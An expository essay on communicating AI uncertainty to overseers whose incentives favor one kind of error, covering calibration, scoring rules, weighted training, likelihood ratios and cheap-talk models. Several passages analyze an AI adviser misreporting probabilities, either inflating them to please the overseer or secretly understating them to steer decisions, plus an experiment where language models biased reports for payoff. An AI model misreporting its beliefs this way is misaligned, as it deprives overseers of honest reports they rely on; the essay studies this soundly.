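# Communicating Uncertainty to Overseers Whose Incentives Favor One Kind of Error

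## Two kinds of error and an overseer who fears one more

Many AI systems advise a person who then makes the decision. Software scores a mammogram for signs of cancer, and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back. Software tracks an approaching aircraft, and a ship's captain decides whether to fire. The overseer is whoever receives the system's report and makes the final decision or can overrule it. Overseers rarely face equal consequences for the two kinds of error, because courts, superiors and voters tend to punish one much more harshly than the other. The system's designer therefore has to decide how it should state uncertainty to someone with a strong reason to lean one way, and how to keep it from learning to report whatever that person leans toward.

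"Acting" here means taking the protective step, such as ordering a biopsy, detaining a defendant or intercepting a ship. An overseer who does not act when the feared condition is present commits a miss, or false negative. One who acts when the condition is absent commits a false alarm, or false positive. The cost ratio is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Each party has its own cost ratio, so a patient, a hospital and a doctor can have different ratios for the same X-ray.

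Breast screening is a familiar medical example. *How radiologists think* (The Health Care Blog, 2016) describes a healthy woman who thanks her doctor for a normal mammogram, though the doctor had no part in keeping her healthy. A woman whose cancer the doctor missed was promised early detection, and she may well sue. Missed cancers on mammograms are a common reason for lawsuits, and the profession has chosen to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers.

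The US Navy made both errors in the Persian Gulf within fourteen months. In 1987 an Iraqi warplane attacked the frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The captain and the weapons officer accepted responsibility for the failure to defend the ship and agreed to end their careers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brindel Quoted*. The Navy then clarified that commanders "do not have to be shot at before responding," as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff put it in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). In July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes*, during a gunfight with Iranian speedboats, mistook an airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down. This killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

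*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy history of the incident, reports that radar on the cruiser *Vincennes* had shown the airliner climbing and sending a civilian code. The commander of a nearby frigate had judged the aircraft to be civilian but kept this to himself because he assumed the cruiser had better information. The investigating admiral recommended no discipline, and the cruiser's captain later received a Legion of Merit. The chairman held that the captain had to treat any "possible 'hostile'" as he would an F-14.

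Two incidents prove little about incentives in general. The captain of the *Vincennes* had less than five minutes to decide, and he had reason to fear for his crew's lives, whatever the effect on his career. False alarms have other causes too. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that a command investigation into how the Navy shot down its own jet found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Still, an officer in the Gulf in 1988 could see that a miss had ended two careers, and a year later that a false alarm with almost eight times as many dead had brought no punishment.

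### Probabilities, recommendations and the action threshold

An adviser can give the overseer the probability that a condition is present, or a recommendation such as "biopsy" or "do not engage." A recommendation combines that probability with somebody's judgment of how much worse one kind of error is than the other, even if nobody wrote that judgment down. Two overseers who agree on the probability can therefore disagree about the recommendation without either being mistaken about the facts.

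Probabilities can be judged on calibration and discrimination. They are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 30% of the cases given a 30% probability turn out positive. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (Gao, Parameswaran and Peng, 2017) applies this condition to every band of scores, requiring the scores in the band to add up, on average, to the number of positive cases in it. Discrimination is the ability to separate positive cases from negative ones, regardless of the exact probabilities assigned. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) illustrates the difference with a model for prostate cancer. Dividing all the model's predicted risks by ten doesn't change the ranking of patients, so discrimination stays the same. But a man at 40% risk is then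 told 4%, declines the biopsy and may have an aggressive cancer that goes untreated.

Let *p* be the probability that the condition is present, *F* the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss, and assume that correct decisions cause no loss. The ratio of *F* to *M* determines how high *p* must be before acting makes sense.

Expected cost of acting: (1 − *p*) × *F*. Expected cost of not acting: *p* × *M*.

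Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, which means when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The formula can also show how bad someone considers a miss, given their threshold. As Vickers and colleagues explain, a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so treats missing that cancer as nine times as bad as doing a needless biopsy.

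*M* should include only harm that acting would have prevented, so the threshold also depends on how well the protective step works. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients, and suppose that the side effect is as bad as a heart attack. If the drug cuts the risk of heart attack by a tenth, it is worth taking for patients whose risk without it is at least 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%.

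The derivation treats *p* as the true probability for the case at hand, which no real system can guarantee. Gao and colleagues prove that when cases almost never repeat exactly, no test on a sample of outcomes can reliably certify that a system's scores are close to the true probability of each case. An evaluator with enough outcomes can, however, check calibration, which is a weaker property. They also prove that an overseer whose only information is a calibrated score minimizes expected loss by applying the threshold to the score as if it were the true probability. This condition is rarely met, because doctors and officers nearly always have information that the system lacks.

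### A thousand cases

Suppose a calibrated system reports on 1,000 cases. It gives 600 of them a probability of 1%, 300 a probability of 5% and 100 a probability of 30%. Because the system is calibrated, the three groups contain 6, 15 and 30 positive cases, 51 in all. A miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm for the public, so the public's threshold is 10%. A miss is 49 times as bad for the overseer personally, so the overseer's threshold is 2%. The table measures harm in units of one false alarm.

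| Policy | Cases acted on | False alarms | Misses | Cost to the public | Cost to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 51 | 459 | 2,499 |
| Act above 10% (public's threshold) | 100 | 70 | 21 | 259 | 1,099 |
| Act above 2% (overseer's threshold) | 400 | 355 | 6 | 409 | 649 |
| Always act | 1,000 | 949 | 0 | 949 | 949 |

Following the personal threshold raises the public's loss from 259 to 409. The whole increase comes from the 300 cases at 5%. Acting on them prevents 15 misses and adds 285 false alarms, or 19 false alarms for every miss prevented. The public would accept up to 9 and the overseer up to 49. A somewhat lopsided overseer, who weighs a miss between 9 and 19 times as heavily as a false alarm, would do no harm here because no case falls between that overseer's threshold and the public's. The harm a personal ratio does depends on how many cases fall between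 the two thresholds.

The system is worth having even when this overseer uses it. Without it, the overseer would know only the overall rate of 5.1%. Because that is above 2%, the overseer would act every time, at a public cost of 949. A system that gave every case 5.1% would be perfectly calibrated but would change nothing, because it would have no discrimination.

### Where a personal cost ratio comes from

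Lawsuits are the best-measured source of this imbalance. In the US Military Health System, active-duty patients cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but their families can, and so can active-duty patients treated at civilian hospitals. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used these differences, along with base-hospital closures that moved patients from one legal regime to the other. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*, NBER's 2018 summary of the results, reports that inpatients who could not sue received about 5% less care and 22% less diagnostic testing, with no evidence of worse outcomes. The published paper, *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber 2019), calls the evidence on spending "suggestive." Military doctors are also more often on salary than other doctors, and soldiers are healthier than most patients. Even so, the 22% is hard to explain unless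 some of those tests protected doctors more than they helped patients.

Doctors seem to act on the blame they expect. A study by the Center for Studying Health System Change, reported by Insurance Journal (2013), found that doctors who worried more about malpractice ordered more tests for Medicare patients, whether or not their state had adopted the common limits on lawsuits. Their actual risk did not predict their behavior. Doctors also fear being blamed for too little testing more than for too much. In a survey that HealthWorks Collective reported secondhand, 83% thought they could easily be sued for omitting a test that was indicated, and 21% thought they could be sued for ordering one that was not.

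Fear of blame can also discourage action. According to MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?*, Frakes and Gruber later found that military doctors with immunity from lawsuits performed about 4% *more* cesarean sections. A cesarean can itself be the error that leads to a lawsuit, so liability discourages doctors from performing one.

The visibility of an error matters as much as the law. A missed cancer is eventually discovered, but a needless biopsy looks prudent, and a defendant whom a judge detains for no good reason never gets the chance to prove the judge wrong. Elected officials answer for disasters far more often than for unnecessary precautions. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, include this imbalance in a model of whether a clinic should use AI to read scans. They assume an 80% chance that someone will notice a cancer missed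 because of the AI, and an extra penalty of 30 for the clinic if someone does. They assume only a 1% chance that anyone will notice a cancer found thanks to the AI, and an extra reward of 5. The expected extra penalty for each such miss is therefore 24, and the expected extra reward for each such success is 0.05. In their example, the AI more than doubles the benefit from better diagnoses, yet the clinic still does slightly better by its own accounting without it. The numbers are invented for illustration, so the result shows only that such a reversal is possible. Experiments with mock jurors give some evidence of how people assign blame when an AI was involved.

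An overseer's behavior is a poor guide to the overseer's cost ratio. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments for veterans, where patients are assigned to radiologists almost at random. If the radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often should have missed fewer cases, but they missed more. *The role of diagnostic skill*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, attributes this to differences in skill: a radiologist who reads X-rays less accurately and considers misses costly is right to diagnose more patients, and will still overlook some cases. The researchers estimate that equal skill would remove 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates, and equal cost ratios 29%. The average radiologist in the study treated a miss as 6.71 times as costly as a needless diagnosis. The study cannot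 establish whether 6.71 is the right ratio for patients, because its welfare calculations assume that society's ratio is the average radiologist's.

### When a high ratio is right

Some public bodies have chosen cost ratios not far below 49 to 1, though a ratio that high sounds like cowardice. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, based its rules for urgent cancer referral on a threshold of 3%, a ratio of about 32 to 1. If at least 3% of people with given symptoms have cancer, a family doctor should send the patient for investigation. Few recommendations in the previous guideline had gone below 5%. The committee wanted earlier diagnosis, weighed the clinical and financial costs of more referrals, and settled on 3%, with a lower but unstated threshold for children. NICE published the 3% threshold in *Suspected cancer* (2015), so any doctor or patient can read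 it and object to it.

The right ratio varies with the condition and the protective step. Vickers and colleagues think a risk threshold under 2 or 3% would be hard to justify for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for a skin biopsy, which is much safer. Specialists can also disagree about a single procedure. Vickers and colleagues consider it unreasonable to demand a risk above 20% before accepting a prostate biopsy, but the more recent *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings* tests thresholds of 20%, 25% and 30%. Compared with a fixed rule based on a blood marker, its model at 30% avoided 65 biopsies and missed six additional significant cancers, a tradeoff the study describes as suitable for some men, such as those with a limited life expectancy.

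So asymmetry alone is not a fault. A ratio is justified when it reflects the harm each error does to the people affected, and personal to the extent that it reflects the consequences for the overseer. One test is whether the overseer would keep the same ratio if nobody could assign blame afterward. The military hospitals made roughly this comparison possible. The test is imperfect because some fear of blame makes people careful. *Malpractice claim fears and the costs of treating Medicare patients* estimates defensive medicine at 8 to 20% of costs, but the top figure assumes doctors with no malpractice worries, and according to the study, society would probably not be best off with such doctors.

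### Belief, report and cost ratio

An overseer may act too often because the probability the system arrived at is wrong, because its report misstates that probability, or because the cost ratio that turns the report into a decision is wrong. These errors need different remedies, and the thousand cases show how easily one can be mistaken for another.

Suppose the system keeps the same beliefs but divides every probability by ten in its reports. The overseer, still using a threshold of 2%, now acts only on the 100 riskiest cases, which are reported as 3%. The false report gives the public its best result, a loss of 259. This works only while the overseer trusts the numbers, and it misleads anyone else who reads them. A colleague using the public's threshold of 10% would never act.

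Now suppose the system has learned to please the overseer and reports 30% for the 300 cases it believes are at 5%. The overseer was going to act on those cases anyway, so the decisions and the numbers of false alarms and misses stay the same. But an inspector who applies the public's threshold to the record will now find 400 cases at 30% and approve of every action, although only 45 of the 400, about 11%, are positive. The inspector will take the inflated figures as evidence, when they reflect how the overseer weighs the two kinds of error. The inspector could detect this by checking calibration, but not by checking the decisions alone.

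More accurate forecasts cannot settle whose relative weighting of the two errors the system should use. A committee can set the weighting in public, as NICE did, or the system's designers can ask the overseer. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* describes an interview in which a doctor rates, from 0 to 100, how much regret each kind of error would bring. These ratings determine the doctor's threshold. Of the two hypothetical doctors in the example, one rates failing to give necessary treatment at 50 and the other at 70. The ratings do not separate regret on the patient's behalf from dread of a lawsuit, so a system that adopted the resulting threshold could be acting on both.

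## What decision theory says the report should contain

A recommendation weighs the two kinds of error the same way for every reader, whereas a probability lets readers apply their own weights. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that sells one skin-disease model to many healthcare providers. The providers offer different treatments and weigh errors differently, and a new treatment can change a provider's weights. The company can't know all these weights when it trains the model, but it doesn't need to if the model outputs probabilities.

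Readers cannot recover the probability from a recommendation. Suppose the system in the 1,000-case example reported only "act" or "don't act," using the overseer's threshold of 2%. A reader with the public's threshold of 10% could not tell the 5% cases from the 30% cases. Because about 11% of the flagged cases are positive, that reader would do best to act on all of them, as the overseer does.

### Why a reader can act on a calibrated score

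A reader who sees only a calibrated score should compare it with the action threshold as if it were the true probability. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) illustrate this rule with the decision to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting wet without it has a loss of 0.9, so the reader should take it whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 10%.

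Gao and colleagues give a short proof that holds for any pair of costs. A reader who sees only the score cannot distinguish cases with the same score, so must apply one policy to all of them. If *n* cases have score *p*, then *np* of them are positive, because the scores are calibrated. Acting on all *n* cases therefore costs *n*(1 − *p*) × *F*, and not acting costs *np* × *M*. These are the costs that produced the action threshold, so the same threshold applies. The choice for one score does not affect the others, so choosing the lower-cost option for each score gives the lowest total.

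Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that a score must be calibrated if acting as if it were true is the best policy for every possible decision. Suppose that cases with a score of 30% are positive only 5% of the time. Anyone whose threshold for acting lies between 5% and 30% will act on these cases and be worse off than if they hadn't.

Calibration also lets readers accurately compute their average loss in advance from the scores. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call this guarantee "no surprises" in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*. Zhao and colleagues consider it valuable because a hospital may never learn what happened to some of its patients. They also caution that such guarantees hold on average over a population, not for individual cases.

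Real scores are never perfectly calibrated, but small errors cause limited losses. For decisions with payoffs from 0 to 1 and scores that are off by *e* on average, Gopalan and Hu prove that the reader hurt most by the errors loses between *e*² and 2*e*. If scores are off by an average of five percentage points, that reader loses between 0.25% and 10% of the full range of payoffs. These bounds are far apart because an error changes a decision only if it moves the score across the reader's threshold. If a system reports 50% for every case when the true rate is 55%, a reader whose threshold is just above 50% gets every decision wrong. But if scores are spread evenly from 5% to 100% and all are five points too high, each reader makes mistakes only on the few cases near their threshold.

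### Why calibration is not enough

The theorem compares ways of using a score, but it doesn't establish whether the score is useful. For example, reporting 5.1% for all 1,000 cases satisfies the theorem, yet it leads the overseer to act on everyone.

A proper scoring rule can detect this failure. Such a rule gives the forecaster the best expected result for reporting its true belief. One example is squared error: the penalty for reporting *r* is (1 − *r*)² if the condition is present and *r*² if it is absent. For a forecaster who believes the probability is *q*, the expected penalty is

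*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is zero only when the report equals the belief. The second is smaller when the forecaster has good reason to be confident that the event will or won't happen, so the rule rewards discrimination as well as honesty. A constant report of 5.1% and the original scores are both calibrated, but the average penalty in the 1,000 cases is 0.048 for the constant report and 0.041 for the original scores.

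A designer might instead score the system by how well its overseer's decisions turn out. Gopalan and Hu show that this is also a proper scoring rule, provided the overseer responds to each report in their own best interest. But when the overseer has only two options, the score depends only on which side of the threshold the report falls. The rule would therefore not penalize a system that pleases its overseer by reporting 30% for cases it believes are at 5%.

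Squared error closes this gap because it is proportional to the average loss of readers at every threshold from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. Reporting 30% instead of 5% would mislead everyone whose threshold lies between the two, so the expected penalty rises from 0.0475 to 0.11. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues describe how all proper scoring rules can be built from single-threshold rules. Scoring a system for many possible readers therefore discourages distortions that its actual overseer would never notice.

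An overall calibration check can also miss errors that cancel out. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease model that is accurate across the population but wrong for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the average much. Multicalibration requires the scores to match frequencies within each of many chosen groups as well as overall.

### One predictor for many cost ratios

Full calibration is hard to achieve when there are many possible outcomes. A model that distinguishes dozens of skin diseases reports a list of probabilities, and the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of diseases. No hospital has enough patients to check the disease frequencies for each list. Zhao and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, *decision calibration*, which distinguishes between predictions only when the difference could change someone's decision.

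An evaluator starts with a set of loss functions, each giving one kind of reader's loss for every combination of action and outcome. The evaluator computes each reader's average loss twice, once with outcomes drawn from the model's own probabilities and once with the real outcomes. The model is decision-calibrated for this set if the two averages agree for every reader, even when one reader uses another's decision rule. Readers in the set then know what losses to expect and cannot do better by using another reader's rule. If readers choose among a limited number of actions, the amount of data needed grows much more slowly. Zhao and colleagues built an algorithm that adjusts an existing model to make it decision-calibrated, and it improved decisions on images of skin lesions and everyday objects.

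Developers often check only a weaker guarantee, that a model's top answer is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to decision calibration for readers who consider all wrong answers equally bad and who may say "I don't know" at a fixed, smaller loss. The guarantee doesn't cover a dermatologist who thinks missing a melanoma is far worse than wrongly suspecting one.

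A constant score can still pass these tests. *Omniprediction* is more demanding because it compares the predictor with rules that use the details of each case. *Omnipredictors* (2021) takes a family of loss functions and a benchmark class of rules, such as the simple formulas a hospital might otherwise use. For each loss function, some adjustment of the predictor's output must do almost as well as the best rule in the class for that loss. A designer can then train one model and choose the loss function later without retraining, as *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) points out. A constant score fails whenever some rule in the class does appreciably better than treating everyone alike.

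The true probabilities would satisfy this requirement for any family of losses, but nobody has them. According to Gopalan and Hu, multicalibration over a rich enough set of groups is sufficient for a broad family of losses. Later work found conditions that are easier to meet. The guarantee is relative to a benchmark class of rules, so a poor predictor can qualify if every rule in the class is poor.

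Engineers can recalibrate a system already in use with Pool Adjacent Violators, a standard procedure that requires few resources. It replaces raw scores with observed frequencies and merges neighboring groups wherever a higher score would otherwise get a lower frequency. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues prove that the result performs nearly as well as the best order-preserving adjustment for every proper scoring rule at once. Engineers therefore don't need to ask how much worse the system's readers consider one kind of error than the other.

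### Training a system on the overseer's costs

Many designers instead account for how bad each error is during training. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they weight errors on pneumonia cases 99 times as heavily, so that the system learns what its users care about. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared this with training a system without the weights and applying them afterward.

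They used 91,324 chest X-rays, each with a label for one condition or for no finding, and a standard image-recognition network. Pneumonia appeared in about 0.3% of the training images. In the first regime, pneumonia images carried 99 times the weight of any others. In the second, the network trained on the ordinary, unweighted penalty, which is a proper scoring rule. The researchers then converted each pneumonia probability *q* into

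99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*).

This score minimizes the weighted penalty for a system that believes *q*, so both regimes had the same target. The researchers trained each version five times, for 40 passes through the data, and judged both by the weighted penalty on test images.

For pneumonia, training without the weights did better at every epoch and in every run. At each run's best epoch, its average weighted loss was about 7% lower. Its worst run had a lower loss (0.755) than the best run with the weights (0.796). The researchers repeated the comparison, placing the extra weight on other chest conditions and on the hardest category in two sets of everyday photographs.

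| Category with 99 times the weight | Average loss, weights in training | Average loss, weights applied afterward | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat photographs | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree photographs | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

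The runs of the two regimes overlapped only for infiltration. The final classifications improved less than the scores. A measure that credits correct classifications according to their weight rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration. Autor and colleagues expected this, because a better score changes the classification only when the score crosses a cutoff.

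Autor and colleagues explain the result by noting that, in training, the system has to both learn to tell X-rays apart and choose a score given what it has learned. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive for learning. With a weight of 99, the best score for a patient with a 5% chance of pneumonia is 84%, and for a patient with a 30% chance it is 98%. Once both patients get high scores, learning to distinguish them does little to reduce the penalty. The weights do strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so Autor and colleagues allow that weighted training could be better where the early stages of learning are very easy.

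A simpler explanation is statistical noise. With a weight of 99, roughly 200 pneumonia images carry almost a quarter of the total weight in training, so the system may learn features peculiar to those images. Autor and colleagues reject a related explanation, that unweighted estimates are more efficient. They argue that the unweighted system should then perform better even without the adjustment, and it does not. This argument is weak, because unadjusted probabilities would do badly on a weighted penalty however much the system had learned. The practical lesson is the same under either explanation.

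This lesson may matter less for yes-or-no questions. Three of the four researchers had earlier studied systems that only decide whether pneumonia is present, and found an effect that went in the same direction but was economically small. Many overseers face this kind of question, so building costs into training may do little harm to what their systems learn.

The weighted system still produces scores that are easy to misread. A score of 50% means a 1% chance of pneumonia. A doctor who thinks a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and who doesn't know about the weights, will act on every score above 10%, and so will treat every patient whose true risk is above about 0.1%. The system has already weighted a miss 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, so the doctor is behaving as if a miss were 9 × 99 = 891 times as bad. If the designer discloses the weights, readers can reverse the formula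 and recover the probability.

### Probability or likelihood ratio

A probability includes the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the cases under consideration. A likelihood ratio leaves it out and measures only how strongly the evidence points to the condition. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, teach eye doctors to combine the two by converting the base rate to odds:

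odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a scan has a likelihood ratio of 10. In a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, the scan raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of 9%. In a clinic where 5% have it, the odds rise from 1:19 to 10:19, or 34%. A doctor whose threshold for acting is 10% should act in the second clinic but not in the first, even though the scans are identical.

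Likelihood ratios are useful when a system moves to a place with a different base rate. *BIMS-GA*, a study of biological markers for pancreatic cancer, reports a ratio of 7.7 for a positive result. In the study's own data, which deliberately included many tumors, a positive result meant a 90% chance of cancer. The same ratio gives a 46% chance where one person in ten has the disease, and 29% where one in twenty does. *Likelihood Ratio Approach and Clinical Interpretation of Laboratory Tests* (Fierz and Bossuyt, 2021) recommends that laboratories report likelihood ratios because different tests for the same substance often use different scales and arbitrary units, which doctors struggle to interpret.

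An overseer who receives a finished probability can easily count the base rate twice. In the clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, the system reports 34%. The doctor remembers that the disease is rare and weighs the 34% against that fact as if it were new evidence. If the doctor multiplies the odds of 10 to 19 by the base-rate odds of 1 to 19, the result is 10 to 361, or 2.7%. The doctor's estimate is then lower than it was before the scan, even though the scan made disease more likely. If the treatment threshold is 10%, the doctor sends home a patient who should be treated. When more than half of patients have the condition, the same mistake makes the estimate too high.

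A likelihood ratio avoids this mistake but has other problems. The overseer has to do the arithmetic and needs a sound base rate to start from. The ratio can also change if a new clinic sees milder cases than those in the original data. It doesn't prevent other kinds of double counting, either. If a doctor is already suspicious because of a shadow on the scan, multiplying that suspicion by a ratio based on the same shadow counts the shadow twice.

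Reporting a likelihood ratio instead of a probability also gives an overseer who wants to act more room to justify it, because the overseer, not the system, then chooses the base rate. With a ratio of 10 and a threshold of 10%, acting is justified once the base rate exceeds about 1.1%. A doctor who would rather act can claim that the local rate is slightly higher than that, and few people could prove otherwise.

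The simplest solution is to report the probability together with the base rate behind it. A reader given "34%, assuming that 5% of patients like this have the disease" can recover the ratio of 10 and apply it to a different base rate. Stating the base rate also makes it clear that the 34% already accounts for the disease's rarity.

### When the overseer knows something the system does not

The theorem about calibrated scores does not cover doctors who also examine the patient and form their own degree of confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a calibrated score can mislead even a rational user in this situation. They call a user rational if an increase in the score or in the user's own confidence, with nothing else changed, never makes the user less willing to act.

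Their proof constructs cases in which no such user can make the best decisions. The table below follows that construction with illustrative numbers for 600 patients. Each filled cell represents 100 patients and gives the share who have the disease.

| Doctor's own suspicion | Score of 8% | Score of 11% | Score of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | none | none |
| Medium | 2% | 20% | none |
| High | 20% | 2% | 20% |

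The scores are calibrated, since the cells in each column average to the score at the top. The doctor's suspicion is also informative: the disease rate is 2% at low suspicion, 11% at medium and 14% at high. With a threshold of 10%, the doctor should act in the three cells at 20%. But no sensible doctor would do this, because it means treating patients with a score of 11% when suspicion is medium and sending home patients with the same score when suspicion is high. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the best decisions give a total loss of 294, the best a rational doctor can manage is 374, and following the score alone gives 474.

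Real data are unlikely to be this perverse, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe their own examples as stylized. But they prove that the problem can arise even when the score is the exact probability given all the system's inputs, because the doctor may have other information. Their remedy is to *align* the score with the user's confidence, so that the true frequency never falls when the score rises and confidence rises or stays the same. One way to do this is to calibrate the scores separately at each level of user confidence. In the table, the system would then report 2% or 20%, depending on the cell.

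To see whether misalignment matters in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analyzed 15,063 judgments by 471 people who received AI advice on four tasks: dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognizing cities and guessing incomes. Advice improved people's judgments on all four. People with advice outperformed the AI alone only on the city task, which also had the least misalignment. This is weak evidence because the four tasks differ in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urge caution. A later experiment, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), varied the degree of alignment within a single card game with 703 participants. Better alignment was associated with better results, and recalibrating the AI to the players' confidence improved both. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds that alignment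 makes the best policy easier to learn from experience, even when the alignment is somewhat imperfect.

When scores are adjusted to the overseer's confidence, separate calibration guards against a system that simply agrees with its overseer. The score can rise with a doctor's suspicion only as far as the outcomes justify. If fear of lawsuits makes a doctor highly suspicious of everyone, high suspicion will predict little and barely change the scores.

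This protection depends on good records. The doctor must state a level of confidence before seeing the score, and even that may not keep the two independent. In an experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (*As Confidence Aligns*, 2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgments moved toward the AI's, and that the effect could persist after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct reduced this effect. Evaluators also need to know how cases turned out at each level of confidence. They cannot know this for defendants a judge has detained, so a score that follows the judge's confidence may only duplicate it.

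## Models of advice to an overseer whose costs differ from the public's

In the 1,000-case example, honest reports lead the overseer to act on the 300 cases at 5%, which raises the public's cost from 259 to 409. A system trained to minimize the public's cost could therefore do better by misreporting its beliefs. Economists have studied such conflicts since the early 1980s, using models in which an adviser knows more than the decision maker and prefers a different decision.

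The crudest response is to understate the risk secretly, as in the earlier example of dividing every probability by ten. Reporting only the 5% cases as 1.5%, which is below the overseer's threshold, lowers the public's cost by the same 150 units as long as the overseer believes the report. But the 15 extra misses raise the overseer's own cost from 649 to 1,099.

Those misses would soon expose the deception. A risk of 1.5% implies four or five positive cases among the 300, but 15 turn up. If the reports were honest, that would happen less than once in 10,000 tries. An overseer who realizes this will read "1.5%" as 5% and act on these cases again, which returns the public's cost to 409. One who stops trusting the system will act on all 1,000 cases, at a cost of 949. That is 540 more than with honest reports, so one batch of cases without trust cancels the savings from more than three batches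 of deception.

### Why overseers stop believing exact reports

A sensible overseer would anticipate the trick before seeing any outcomes. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an adviser can convey to someone who knows that the adviser has different aims. In their model, an example of what economists call *cheap talk*, the adviser sees the facts and then sends a message that nobody can verify and that has no direct effect on either side's payoff.

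Suppose a patient's illness has a severity between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A doctor wants the intensity of treatment to equal the severity. The adviser knows the severity and would like the treatment to be 0.12 lower. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wants. (In the textbook version the adviser wants more treatment, which is the mirror image.)

If the doctor takes exact reports at face value, an adviser who sees a severity of 0.50 will report 0.38. If the doctor expects this and adds 0.12 to every report, the adviser will subtract 0.24 instead, and the doctor will have to add more. No exact scale is stable, because the adviser always gains by reporting a slightly lower number than the doctor expects.

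Reports of broad ranges can remain credible because a lie would change the treatment a lot. Suppose the adviser says only whether the severity is below or above 0.74, and the doctor responds with the middle of the range, 0.37 or 0.87. An adviser who sees 0.80 would like a treatment of 0.68. The truth leads to a treatment 0.19 too high and a lie to one 0.31 too low, so the adviser tells the truth. An adviser who sees exactly 0.74 wants 0.62, and the two possible treatments are each 0.25 away. The boundary must be where the adviser is indifferent, since anywhere else some advisers near it would prefer to lie.

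An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Wolitzky (2024) proves in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that every equilibrium of this model has a limited number of ranges. In the example, each range must be shorter than the one below it by 0.48, which is four times the disagreement, so a larger disagreement leaves room for fewer ranges. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Truthful AI Advisors* that disagreements of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 allow at most 7, 4, 3 and 2 ranges. The model also always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the adviser's messages mean nothing and the doctor ignores them.

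In the 1,000 cases the overseer can only act or not act, and communication can fail completely if nobody can check the reports. If some message would lead the overseer not to act, a system that minimizes the public's cost will send it for every case below the public's threshold of 10%, including the 1% and 5% cases. These 900 cases contain 21 positives, or 2.3%. An overseer with a cost ratio of 49 to 1 acts on a risk of 2.3%, so this overseer acts on every case whatever the message, at a cost of 949 to both sides. Honest reports would reduce the cost to 409 for the public and 649 for the overseer, but the overseer has no reason to believe them.

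Communication is possible when the disagreement is slightly smaller. An overseer with a cost ratio of 39 to 1 has a threshold of 2.5% and will not act on a risk of 2.3%. The overseer can then safely believe the system's report of "low" or "high," and the public's cost is 259.

Language models in the adviser's role do not follow this theory closely. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models a number between 0 and 1 and a payoff for getting a reader to guess slightly too high. Without further hints, the models rarely used ranges. They typically reported the number plus their exact bias, so a reader who knew the bias could subtract it. An overseer who doesn't know the bias couldn't make that correction. Telling the models to maximize their payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference. When a prompt stated how many ranges to use, the reasoning models gave a correct range in 20% to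 99% of messages, so they can behave strategically but don't do so unprompted.

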